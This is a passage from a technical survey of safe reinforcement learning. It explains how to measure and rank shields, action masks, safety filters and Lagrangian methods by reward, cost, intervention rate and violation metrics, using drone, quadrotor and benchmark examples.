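| Mean actions, all episodes | 14 | 5.5 |
| Mean actions, deliveries only | 14 | 8 |
| Total actions divided by deliveries | 14 | 11 |
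| Crashes per delivery | 0 | 1 |

The mean number of actions over all episodes counts a crash as a quick finish. If Q crashed after its first action instead of its third, its mean would improve from 5.5 to 4.5.

The mean over deliveries excludes crashes, and the remaining flights may be the easy ones. Suppose half the parcels go to a near address and half to a far one, and P needs 8 actions for the near address and 20 for the far one, which still averages 14. If Q delivers to the near address in 8 actions but crashes on the way to the far one, it averages 8 actions per delivery, yet it is no faster than P on any flight that both complete. To compare speed, researchers should start both drones from the same states and use only the episodes in which both succeed.

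Dividing all actions by the number of deliveries includes the actions from Q's failed flights. But each crash adds only 3 actions to the total, and damage to the drone isn't counted.

Another option is to count each crash as an episode of the maximum length, but then the result depends on the limit chosen. With a limit of 50 actions, Q's mean becomes (50 + 8)/2 = 29, much worse than P's 14. With a limit of 20, the two drones tie at 14, and with a lower limit Q wins again. The same problem arose with runs that never reach a threshold, where the winner depended on the length of training.

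The return is not a reliable safeguard either, because the ranking can depend on the size of the reward. With a reward of 20 per delivery and −1 per move, P earns 6 on average and Q earns 4.5. With a reward of 10 per delivery, P earns −4 and Q earns −0.5. The order changes at a reward of 17. If a crash ends the episode, the agent can even learn to crash. For example, when a delivery takes 25 moves and earns 20, the agent gets −5 for completing it and −3 for crashing after three moves.

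Reports should therefore give the success rate and the violation rate alongside the action count. P delivers every time, never crashes and takes 14 actions, while Q delivers half the time, crashes half the time and takes 8 actions when it delivers. Few people who saw all three figures would choose Q unless drones were very cheap.

Real experiments have also produced agents that do well on the task while breaking its safety rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an unshielded agent in a grid with slippery cells and lava. The agent converged to a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

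Experimenters choose whether a violation ends the episode, and this choice can change the result. One task in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), a paper on action masks, has actions with six components and a power limit that rules out more than 92 per cent of possible actions. Episodes often ended early because of this limit, so the paper also tested plain PPO without the constraint, to have a baseline that learned. This version scored slightly higher than one of the masks, but it almost always used actions outside the permitted set.

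The rule also affects counts of violations. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight. They let episodes continue after a violation because ending them stopped the unprotected agents from learning. Without protection or penalties, the quadrotor violated a constraint in 82.8 per cent of its training steps. If the first violation had ended the episode, no episode could have contained more than one such step, and the percentage would have been far lower for an equally unsafe agent.

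### Steps, episodes and hours

Training length can be measured in steps, episodes or computing time. Counting episodes biases the comparison when a shield makes them longer. Suppose that early in training an unshielded drone crashes after 10 steps on average, while a shielded one keeps flying for 40. After 1,000 such episodes, the shielded drone has had 40,000 steps to learn from and the unshielded one 10,000. On a learning curve plotted against episodes, the shielded drone would appear to learn faster even if the shield had only provided more data.

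For this reason, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) plots its main learning curves against steps. The agents learned a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a collision can lose the game. Shields prevented many early losses, so games lasted longer, and comparing agents after the same number of games would have favoured the shielded ones. All agents trained for 270,000 steps, and the shielded agents still earned more reward during training.

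Agents that take the same number of steps may not receive the same amount of information. Some of the shields in this study were "informed", meaning they also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each action they blocked. The agent learned about the blocked action without taking it, so no step was counted. This is a real advantage of the method, but a plot against steps does not show where it comes from.

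In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) plotted the same training against episodes, steps and computing time. Their shield starts without a model of the environment and builds one from the agent's experience. They tested it on seven tasks, with 30 runs of each method on each task. To reach a given performance, the shielded agents usually needed about as many episodes and steps as the unshielded ones, but much more computing time. They needed fewer episodes on some tasks, and more steps on two, a grid world and a simulated sidewalk.

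The time the shield added depended on the task. In the grid world, the whole experiment took 177 seconds without the shield and 4,549 with it, about 26 times as long. In a car-racing simulator, it took 7,650 seconds without the shield and 12,532 with it, only 1.6 times as long, because the simulator itself was slow.

A method that needs fewer steps can still need more computing time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a quadrotor with a safety filter, a kind of shield that makes the smallest correction needed to keep an action safe. They also penalised corrections and started each episode from a safe state. With these three changes, the quadrotor passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than with standard training. But each step took about five times as long, 11.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3, so reaching that return took about twice as much computing time.

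In a more detailed simulator, the times per step were 16.4 and 14.4 milliseconds. If the saving in steps were the same there, the filtered agent would need less than half the time. On a real drone that acts 50 times a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds with or without a filter, so a filter that finishes within that time causes no delay.

Some of the computing happens before training starts, so a learning curve doesn't show it. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) built a shield for a simulated bouncing ball in 19 minutes by sampling each action's possible outcomes. Building one with a formal analysis tool, which makes the shield safe by construction, took 41 hours.

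Steps are therefore the best default, and they matter most when the agent learns on a real machine. Computing time is also worth reporting when training takes place in a simulator and the safety mechanism is slow. Episodes are the right unit when starting a new one takes the most effort, for example if a person has to put the robot back each time. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports crashes and the overhead of shielding during training in separate tables, so readers can decide how much overhead they would accept to avoid a crash.

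### How often the safety mechanism steps in

For a shield that replaces or corrects actions, the intervention rate over *T* steps is

(number of steps in which the executed action differs from the chosen one) / *T*.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines this rate as the probability that the agent proposes an unsafe action, averaged over the states that the shielded agent visits. According to the paper, a high rate indicates a mismatch between the shield and the agent.

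A low rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may have learned the rule or the shield may be too lax. A drone that never leaves its starting cell also has a rate of zero. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields with an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent might act safely most of the time and hardly test them.

The rate also does not measure the size of the changes. A filter that adjusts the steering slightly at every step has a rate of 100 per cent, while one that brakes hard once in a hundred steps has a rate of 1 per cent. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that both frequent and large interventions can pull a system away from the behaviour its designers intended. Studies of correcting filters should therefore also report the average size of a correction.

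Thumm and colleagues tried to reduce the number of emergency stops. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot arm reaches for targets near a person, and a failsafe controller halts the arm if it might hit the person. The failsafe intervened in up to 7.5 per cent of steps early in training and 2.5 per cent later. The researchers then added a check on the agent's whole next action before the arm carries it out. If the action might trigger the failsafe, one version of the check replaces it with a random action that passes, and the other projects it to a nearby action that passes. Both versions cut failsafe interventions to about 0.25 per cent of steps, or from about ten to about one in a full-length episode of 400 steps. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly.

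These percentages count only failsafe interventions. Replacing or projecting an action also changes what the agent chose, so the intervention rate as defined above may not have fallen. The arm does brake less often, which is what matters to the person beside it, but 0.25 per cent is not comparable with a rate that counts every changed action.

A simpler idea is to penalise the agent whenever the shield intervenes. Thumm and colleagues found the penalty hard to tune. On one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the shield intervened, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid interventions above all else and ruined its performance.

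Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had more success with a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. When they raised its weight from 0.1 to 100, the average return stayed between 202 and 214. One plausible reason is that a squared penalty is tiny for small corrections, whereas a fixed penalty is the same for a small correction as for an emergency stop. But the tasks and shields also differed, so the two studies do not show which penalty is better.

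Fewer interventions do not always mean better performance. Brorholt and colleagues added shields to agents after training, including one that had learned to follow another car as closely as possible. They compared ways of choosing a replacement when an agent picked an unsafe action and several safe ones were available.

| How the shield picks a safe action | Driving penalty (lower is better) | Interventions |
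|---|---|---|
| At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| To minimise the driving penalty | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| By the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Shield already active in training | 6,912 | not applicable |

Among the shields added after training, the one that intervened least had the worst driving penalty, and the one that intervened most had the best. The agent trained with the shield did far better than all of them, but a ranking by interventions would leave it out, because it only ever chose from safe actions and so has no intervention count.

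In their pendulum and quadrotor experiments, Krasowski and colleagues reported the opposite pattern, with lower intervention rates often accompanying higher rewards. The two results are compatible. Krasowski's agents learned with the safety mechanism in place, so a low rate could mean that an agent had learned to choose good actions that were also safe. In the car experiment, the agent was fixed and only the choice of replacement varied, so a better route could require an extra intervention.

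### Why masks need a different measure

An action mask never changes an action, so by the definition above its intervention rate is always zero, however much it restricts the agent.

Krasowski and colleagues therefore used a different measure for masking. They divided the average volume of the set of safe actions during an episode by the set's volume at the system's equilibrium, where the quadrotor hovers at its target. They plotted this ratio on the same axis as the intervention rates for replacement and projection, and concluded that replacement relied much less on the safety mechanism than masking did.

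The figures do not support that conclusion. Consider a quadrotor that hovers exactly at its target and chooses only safe actions. With replacement, its intervention rate is 0, but with a mask, its volume ratio is 1, which looks like constant intervention. The ratio also moves in the wrong direction, rising when the mask leaves the agent more freedom. And it depends only on which states the agent visits, not on which actions it would have chosen there without the mask.

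The definition in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) is closer to the one for shields. A mask interferes whenever the agent would have chosen a forbidden action without the mask. The probability of this is easy to calculate when the set of actions is finite. If the drone's policy gives "east" a probability of 0.5 before the mask removes it, the mask interferes with probability 0.5 at that step. Averaging this over the steps of an episode gives a number between 0 and 1, like the intervention rate.

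An agent that has always trained with a mask has never tried the forbidden actions, so a high number may reflect its ignorance of them more than a conflict between the agent and the rule.

Testing the same policy with and without the mechanism also measures reliance, for both masks and shields. Könighofer and colleagues did this with Snake agents whose rewards encouraged risky play. An agent trained without a shield won 870 games when tested without one and 913 with one. An agent trained with an ordinary shield won 698 without it and 906 with it. The two performed almost equally with the shield, but the second relied on it far more. This test requires a simulator, since nobody should remove a real robot's shield to run it.

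### How many actions remain

Some measures of the share of actions that a mechanism leaves available depend heavily on the agent, although they are meant to describe the mechanism. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports a "ratio of allowed actions" for several shields, each with three agents. On one drone-delivery task, the same shield, which tolerates no risk, had a ratio of 0.160 with a greedy agent that ignores safety, 0.762 with an agent that acts at random and 0.987 with a timid agent.

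The ratio seems to measure the share of the agent's chosen actions that the shield allows. On a small corridor task it fell to 0.020. The share of available moves that the shield permits could not be that low, because a grid cell has only a few moves and this shield always permits at least one. So the ratio is closer to 1 minus the intervention rate than to a property of the shield. To compare two shields, researchers should test both with the same agent, or average the share of permitted actions over the same fixed set of states.

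The ratio also has to be read together with the risk the shield accepts. When Heck and colleagues allowed a 20 per cent chance of reaching a bad state, one of their new shields raised the greedy agent's ratio from 0.160 to 0.743, but the agent's chance of reaching a bad state was the full 20 per cent. A shield that blocks nothing would score a perfect 1. *Towards Responsible AI* calls this the transparent shield and says it is of little use because it generally fails to enforce the rule.

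For actions with continuous values, such as motor forces, the share is a ratio of volumes, and it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. In the task with the power limit in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, the permitted set is a six-dimensional ball that fills about 8 per cent of the box around it. This may be less restrictive than it sounds, because a smaller box with 66 per cent of the full range in each dimension would also fill 8 per cent (0.66⁶ ≈ 0.08). On another task in the paper, the permitted set filled 70 per cent of the space on average. Readers cannot tell from these two percentages which mask was stricter in practice.

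The quality of the final policy depends on whether the remaining actions include good ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance that an agent can eventually reach. In its experiments, filtered agents did as well as unconstrained ones, and sometimes better. A mask that removes nine useless actions out of ten can speed up learning without making the final policy worse. But removing even one action can do harm if the best safe route requires it.

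## How is safety scored beside reward?

An intervention rate describes the safety mechanism. To score safety itself, researchers use the cost signal, which records the unsafe events that still happen. One run can produce millions of cost values, and different ways of condensing them into one number can rank the same two methods differently. The rule researchers choose for judging that number together with the reward can also change which method ranks first.

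### Seven measures of cost

Suppose a run lasts *T* steps and *N* episodes. Let c_t be the cost at step *t*, C_i the total cost of episode *i*, C(t) the average cost per episode of the policy after *t* training steps, and *d* the cost limit.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Final cost per episode | average cost of the frozen final policy over test episodes |
| Cost rate | (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T |
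| Share of violating episodes | (number of episodes with C_i > d) / N |
| Mean size of violations | Σ max(C_i − d, 0) / N |
| Time to return to safety | e − s, if the cost rises above *d* at time *s* and is back within it at time *e* |
| Cumulative violation | 1/(d × (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt, from T₀ to T₁ |
| EMCC | average over batches of episodes of the batch's highest value of (longest unbroken costly stretch / episode length) |

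**Final cost per episode** is the quantity that a constrained Markov decision process limits. It leaves out training, and because it is an average, it can be below the limit even when many episodes exceed it. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, a simulated swimming robot trained with TRPO and a PID-controlled multiplier ended with an average cost of 21.3. The limit appears to have been the usual 25, but the robot exceeded it 38 per cent of the time.

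**Cost rate** covers all of training but ignores how the costs are spread over it. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a run that costs 25 in every episode has a rate of 0.025, and so does a run that alternates between 0 and 50. Training for longer can also make high early costs look small. An agent with 10,000 costly steps early on and none later has a rate of 0.01 after a million steps and 0.001 after ten million.

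**The share and the mean size of violations** should be reported together, because two methods with the same total cost can differ in both. If the limit is 25 and ten episodes cost 26 each, all of them violate it, but the mean excess over the ten episodes is only 1. If one episode costs 260 and the other nine cost nothing, only 10 per cent violate the limit, but the mean excess is 23.5.

The ADRC paper reports both measures, which do not always change together. It compares its new controller with the PID controller on a task in which a car pushes a box. With the PPO learning algorithm, the new controller cut the share of training in violation from 62 to 42 per cent, but the mean size hardly changed, from 12.4 to 11.7. With DDPG, the share fell only from 52 to 47 per cent, but the size fell from 7.3 to 2.9. These sizes appear to be averages over all of training, including the safe parts. If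 so, dividing size by share gives the typical excess during a violation, which rose from about 20 to 28 with PPO and fell from about 14 to 6 with DDPG. The PPO runs varied so much that the rise may be chance, but the share alone could not have shown it.

**Time to return to safety** comes from *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which introduces a Lagrangian method with an extra correction during violations. The paper measures this time in epochs, which are batches of training episodes. Recovery time alone doesn't show how often violations happen. Five violations of two epochs each score better than one of ten epochs, although the total time in violation is the same. *CSPO* therefore plots recovery time against the share of epochs in violation. It also reports how much of its return the agent keeps while it recovers, since an agent can always become safe by not doing its task.

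Slow recovery from a violation may be deliberate, because CSPO takes more cautious steps to avoid overshooting when a small change to the policy has a large effect on cost. On a humanoid task, it took an average of 6.2 epochs to recover in such regions, compared with 2.3 where cost was least sensitive. Recovery time can't be measured for a violation that is still going on when training stops. The paper's share of epochs in violation also leaves out the first 30 per cent of training, when an agent has usually learned least about what is unsafe.

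**Cumulative violation** combines the size and duration of violations. Tomilin and colleagues use it in CRAX, where a value of 0.5 means that the average overshoot during training was half the cost limit, *d*. The metric gives a run with a cost of 24 per episode throughout the same score as a run with no cost, because both stay within the limit. It is undefined when the limit is zero, because the formula divides by *d*.

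### Four costly steps, together or apart

The last measure in the table needs an example. Two agents each act for ten steps per episode, and the cost is 1 at every unsafe step:

| Agent | Cost at each step | Cost rate | Longest stretch / length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If all their episodes look like this, the two agents have the same cost rate, but the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed this measure in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* because they consider one long violation more harmful than a few brief ones. They also argue that an agent learns more about the boundary of the unsafe region from brief crossings.

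Whether B is more dangerous depends on the harm. If a costly step means a motor is overloaded, four in a row may burn it out, while A's motor has time to cool. If each new contact means hitting another pedestrian, A is worse. EMCC also changes sharply with small gaps, because a single safe step in the middle of B's stretch would halve B's score.

Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the worst tenth of the batches. In one of their tasks, an agent must get close to the centre of a circle without entering the forbidden region around it. CPO and WCSAC (which limits the average cost of the most expensive episodes) had the same cost rate, 0.11, but different EMCCs. CPO's fell from 0.47 to 0.31 to 0.20 over the three thirds of training, while WCSAC's stayed between 0.50 and 0.57.

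The final policies point the other way. With a limit of 5, CPO ended at a cost of 8.3 and WCSAC at 0.01. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of all in the last two thirds, 0.19, because it had settled on a short path straight through the forbidden region, at a final cost of 9. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC alongside the cost curve. (Each of these results is an average of only three runs.)

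EMCC also depends on the number of episodes in a batch, because it takes the worst one. If one episode in ten contains a long violation, a batch of one episode has a 10 per cent chance of including such a violation, and a batch of ten has a 65 per cent chance. In this study, CPO's batches had ten episodes and WCSAC's had one. The larger batches tended to raise CPO's score, so its lower score is still meaningful, but in other comparisons a difference in batch size could produce a gap between equally safe methods.

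Dividing by episode length does help prevent a method from looking safer just because its episodes are short. In a task where a one-legged robot can fall over and end the episode, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB early in training, mainly because its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC in that period was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB.

### The Safety Gym protocol and what came after

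In 2019, papers on safe learning used different tasks and different measures. Some compared cost curves by eye, and others counted visits to unsafe states. OpenAI then released Safety Gym, a set of 18 tasks in which simulated robots move around hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed reporting three quantities for each run:

- the average return per episode;
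- the average cost per episode;
- the cost rate over the whole of training.

The authors defend the cost rate, their least obvious choice. It counts every unsafe event, including those within the limit, because they argue that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. It is also easy to compare with the limit. Their episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25, so a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit. They acknowledge that the cost rate doesn't distinguish an oscillating run from a steady one and can mislead when runs differ greatly in length.

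Their ranking has two parts. An agent that fails the cost limit is worse than every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. For two agents that meet the limit and have trained for the same number of steps, A dominates B if

return of A ≥ return of B and cost rate of A ≤ cost rate of B,

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. To compare algorithms over many tasks, they divide each result by that of plain PPO and average. For the violation column, they use only the part of the final cost above the limit.

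| Method, all 18 tasks | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO's return was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, but it ranks below both because it clearly violated the limit. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, since TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate. Ray and colleagues also recommend a subset of six tasks for researchers with little computing power. On that subset TRPO-Lagrangian does dominate, but its cost rate is only slightly lower, at 0.322 against 0.323. With three runs per task, a difference that small is meaningless, yet the formal dominance depends on it.

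Later benchmarks kept the cost limit and mostly dropped the cost rate. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor to Safety Gym. Its main tables give the final reward and the final cost as a multiple of the limit, and mark the highest reward within the limit as the best result. Cost during training doesn't affect which method is marked best, but a separate chart shows how often each method's cost was in bands from "strongly unsafe" to "strongly safe". PPO-Lagrangian spent more time at both extremes than CPO did, and the version with a PID controller was strongly unsafe less often.

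Belouadah and colleagues mark their winners in the same way and report recovery separately. CRAX counts how often each method had the highest reward while its cost was below 25. It does report violations during training, but only the cost above the limit, a choice Ray and colleagues had argued against. Counting only the excess makes sense if the limit is a load that a machine tolerates without damage, but not if each unit of cost is a collision, because collisions below the limit do as much harm as those above it.

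### Safe at the end, unsafe on the way

CRAX gives the clearest recent evidence that final costs can miss unsafe behavior during training. Tomilin and colleagues calculated cumulative violation at the easiest level for the four methods whose reward efficiency they reported. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, all four ended within the limit, but three had exceeded it during training. The fourth, FOCOPS, barely learned the task. A humanoid that can hardly walk is unlikely to break a speed limit, so the lack of violations is little evidence of how well FOCOPS handles the constraint.

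P3O learned soonest on average, but it had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks. On the speed-limit task, its average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. This overshoot counts against P3O only if it trains on a real robot.

The measure also shows a benefit of using a PID controller that a table of final results would mostly hide. PPO-PID and PPO-Lagrangian finished with similar results, but PPO-PID violated the limit less on every task where either method violated it.

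On two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, no method exceeded the cost limit. In one, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and in the other, a two-legged walker has to avoid stepping on hazards. Even plain PPO, which ignores cost, ended within the limit on both. At this level, the two tasks therefore test only how much reward a method earns, and zero cumulative violation is not evidence that a safety mechanism works. They still raise the safety statistics, because plain PPO counts as safe on 25 per cent of the easiest tasks solely on the basis of these two. At the hardest level, where the ceiling is lower and the hazards are closer together, plain PPO is not safe on any task.

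Before comparing methods, researchers can run an agent that ignores cost. If it stays within the cost limit, the limit is too loose to test safety on that task.

### Three ways to rank methods on two quantities

Even with good measures of reward and safety, researchers still have to combine them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test case. Its method is given which transitions between states are possible, estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience, and recalculates the shield at intervals as more data comes in. The paper compares this shield with an "oracle" shield that uses the true probabilities.

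In one task, an aircraft has to keep a minimum vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The agent earned slightly more reward with the learned shield than with the oracle because it behaved slightly more riskily. It often visited high-reward states, so the shield had good estimates for them, while rarely visited states had wide margins of uncertainty and looked more dangerous than they were. The shield therefore kept the agent on a familiar route even when a safer one may have existed.

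The paper also varies the number of training episodes between shield updates. Each row below averages 100 repetitions, and the last column is the probability that the final policy produces an unsafe episode.

| Episodes between updates | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94 | 12.9% |
| 500 | 14.99 | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 14.81 | 7.8% |
| 2,000 | 14.72 | 7.0% |

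The rewards differ by less than 2 per cent, but the riskiest version has nearly twice the risk of the safest. Ranking by reward alone would put the 500-episode version first, though few pilots would accept the risk for so small a gain. We can treat the five versions as competing methods and rank them in three ways.

One way to compare methods is to discard those that exceed a safety limit and pick the one with the highest reward from the rest. If at most 5 per cent of episodes may be unsafe, no version qualifies. The 1,500-episode version wins with a limit of 8 per cent, the 1,000-episode version with 9 per cent, and the 500-episode version with 11 per cent.

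The rule matches how people usually write safety requirements, and no amount of reward can make up for a breach. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which lower cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. (Their own dominance rule does not quite follow this argument, because it rewards a lower cost rate however low the rate already is.)

The main drawback is that a small difference in cost near the limit can decide which method wins. On a task where a car drives to a series of goals, Belouadah and colleagues report a return of 27.7 and a cost of 26.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, and a return of 27.1 and a cost of 24.0 for CSPO. The cost limit is 25, so CSPO wins. But the margin of error on PPO-Lagrangian's cost is ±2.0, so it is unclear whether PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit.

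The ranking of methods may also depend on the safety limit chosen. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. Other methods may respond differently, so a ranking at 25 may not hold at 15. Counting how often a method has the highest reward among the safe methods also doesn't show how often it is unsafe. In CRAX, P3O had the highest reward among the safe methods on 8 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and PPO-Lagrangian on 2. But PPO-Lagrangian was safe on 96 per cent of the combinations, compared with 71 per cent for P3O.

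The **set of undominated methods** excludes a method only if another does at least as well on both reward and risk and better on at least one. Only the 250-episode version drops out, because the 500-episode version has more reward and less risk. Nobody has to agree on a limit for harm or on how heavily to weigh it against reward. Anyone who prefers more reward and less risk can choose from the set without missing a better option.

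But the set may exclude almost nothing. In another of Brorholt and colleagues' tasks, a spacecraft-like agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. They tried ten lookahead settings for the shield, from 6 to 200 steps. Each increase lowered both the reward, which fell from 24.61 to 1.24, and the probability of an unsafe episode, which fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, so all ten settings are undominated. An agent that never moves would often be in the set too, since no cost can be lower than zero. A difference of 0.001 can also decide whether a method is in the set, as in the Safety Gym results.

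**A single weighted score** subtracts *w* times the cost from the reward, as a penalty does during training. It always produces a complete ranking and is the right approach when harm has a real price. For example, if a warehouse robot earns its owner money but sometimes breaks crates worth 10 euros, reward and cost are both already in euros.

The version that scores highest depends on *w*, the reward that one percentage point of risk is worth, which is usually unknown. The 500-episode version scores highest when *w* is below about 0.045, the 1,000-episode version when *w* is between 0.045 and 0.13, and the 2,000-episode version when *w* is above 0.13. The 1,500-episode version is undominated and is the best choice under an 8 per cent limit, but it never scores highest at any weight, because its reward lies slightly below the straight line between the 1,000- and 2,000-episode versions. A weighted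 score can therefore miss good compromises.

The weighted score also lets a high enough reward offset any amount of harm. In Brorholt and colleagues' crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road, with a reward of 5.12, and a dangerous one, with a reward of 9.57 and a 40.1 per cent chance of an unsafe episode. The dangerous road gets the higher weighted score whenever *w* is below 0.11. Ray and colleagues point out that researchers cannot work out the right weight from the desired level of safety before running the experiment. CRAX illustrates this with a version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward. It was safe on 88 per cent of the easiest tasks but only 25 per cent of the hardest.

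Dividing reward by cost can still favor an agent that does almost nothing over a capable agent that stays within the cost limit. Ji and colleagues use the ratio of average reward to average cost to compare different implementations of the same algorithm. If costs are measured as multiples of the limit, a nearly idle agent with a reward of 0.1 and a cost of 0.05 has a ratio of 2, while a capable agent with a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.9 has a ratio of about 0.8.

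For most comparisons, it is best to fix a cost limit before the experiment, rank the methods that meet it above those that don't, and plot reward against cost for all methods with margins of error. Readers who need a different limit can then use the plot to find the best method for it. If training takes place in the real world, the cost rate or cumulative violation needs a separate limit.

### When zero violations are guaranteed

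If its assumptions hold, a shield or mask with a hard guarantee scores zero on every measure in this section, because each c_t is zero and there is never a violation to recover from. This score follows from the way the method works, so running the experiment adds no information about safety. A violation would mean that the program has a bug or an assumption is false. For a method without a guarantee, zero violations in a test only put an upper bound on the true violation rate.

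Methods that learn safety from the cost signal cannot match a shield's zero cost rate during training. As Ray and colleagues note, an agent without a memory of past experience or a model of its environment has to keep running into unsafe events to learn about them. A comparison of cost rates between a shield and a Lagrangian method should therefore be read with the knowledge that the shield started with information about what is dangerous, which the Lagrangian method had to learn. If both methods have hard guarantees, all three ranking rules rank them by reward alone.

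Reward then shows how conservative the guarantee is. On the drone's grid, guaranteeing that the drone never enters the no-fly zone lowers the return by 2.1 per flight, the difference between the windy row and the top row. The loss is much larger if the designer wrongly assumes that gusts also reach the top row and push the drone two cells south, because the shield then blocks every route. The drone never enters the no-fly zone, but it stays on its side of the grid for all 50 moves and gets a return of −50.

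Learned methods can be too conservative as well. In CRAX, a Lagrangian version of the algorithm SAC finished with costs of 5.4 and 0.4 on two tasks where the limit was 25. PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowed cost on both tasks and earned more reward. If costs within the limit really are harmless, the SAC version's lower costs are not an advantage.

Whether the assumptions are true sometimes depends on a setting of the shield itself, such as how many steps it looks ahead. At the crossroads, the danger builds up over 100 steps. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, with a 40.1 per cent chance of an unsafe episode, while those that looked at least 100 steps ahead kept it on the safe one. These shields tolerate some risk by design, but their rule covers only the steps they look at, as does any guarantee with a limited horizon.

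More often the doubt is about the model of the environment, such as the assumption that no gust can carry the drone from the top row into the zone. If there is a one-in-ten chance that such gusts exist and are as common as those over the windy row, the overall risk is about 1.4 per cent per flight, a tenth of the risk on the windy row. Test flights cannot reveal this risk if the simulator uses the same model as the shield. A more informative test is to make the simulated wind stronger than the shield assumes and report how quickly violations increase.

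## What must be held equal?

A shield may outperform a Lagrangian method because it is a better way to keep an agent safe, because it ran on a stronger learning algorithm, or because it had a model of the environment that the Lagrangian method lacked. The scores described so far cannot separate these explanations, so the experiment must be designed to separate them.

### One safe set for three mechanisms

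Krasowski and colleagues designed their comparison of replacement, projection and masking so that all three mechanisms used the same information about danger. In their main task, a simulated quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has to hover at a target despite random disturbances. The researchers first computed a set of safe states. From every state in the set, at least one action keeps the quadrotor inside the set under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. All three mechanisms used this same set.

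The researchers combined each mechanism with five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and two versions of PPO, one for continuous and one for discrete actions). They ran each combination ten times, with 200,000 steps per run. They also ran the algorithms without protection as baselines.

Averaged over the five algorithms, replacing unsafe actions with a random safe action earned more reward than projection or masking. This is a little surprising, since a random action seems a crude substitute for the one the agent chose. All three mechanisms used the same safe states and the same learners, so differences in those cannot explain the result.

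The methods still could not use the same range of actions, because the study's mask for continuous actions only works if the permitted actions form a box with the same centre as the full range. Suppose a motor accepts forces from −1 to 1 and those from −0.2 to 1 are safe. The mask can then permit only −0.2 to 0.2, a third of the safe range, while replacement and projection can use all of it. Masking did well on the study's simpler pendulum task and had mixed results on the quadrotor. Its lower average is therefore evidence about this mask more than about masking in general.

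### What the agent learns from a changed action

A learning agent improves its policy from records of what it did and what followed. If a shield changes an action, the record could contain either the action the agent chose or the one the shield executed. Krasowski and colleagues tried four kinds of record.

| Name in the study | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Chosen | As earned |
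| Adaption penalty | Chosen | As earned, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Executed | As earned |
| Both | One record with each action | Penalty only for the chosen action |

The choice of record greatly affected the results. With the penalty, replacement and projection both reached their highest rewards and lowest intervention rates, and on average they beat the unprotected baselines. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement. The main comparison treated the methods equally by using the naive record throughout, but that record suits projection worst.

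*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose that, for the same motor, forces up to 0.4 are safe and 0.2 would be best. Projection turns both 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.4, so both earn the reward for 0.4. An agent that records its chosen actions learns that 0.5 and 0.9 are equally good. Many algorithms improve the policy by following the slope of a learned estimate of each action's value. Between 0.4 and 1 that slope is zero, so an agent choosing forces in that range gets no signal to move back towards 0.2.

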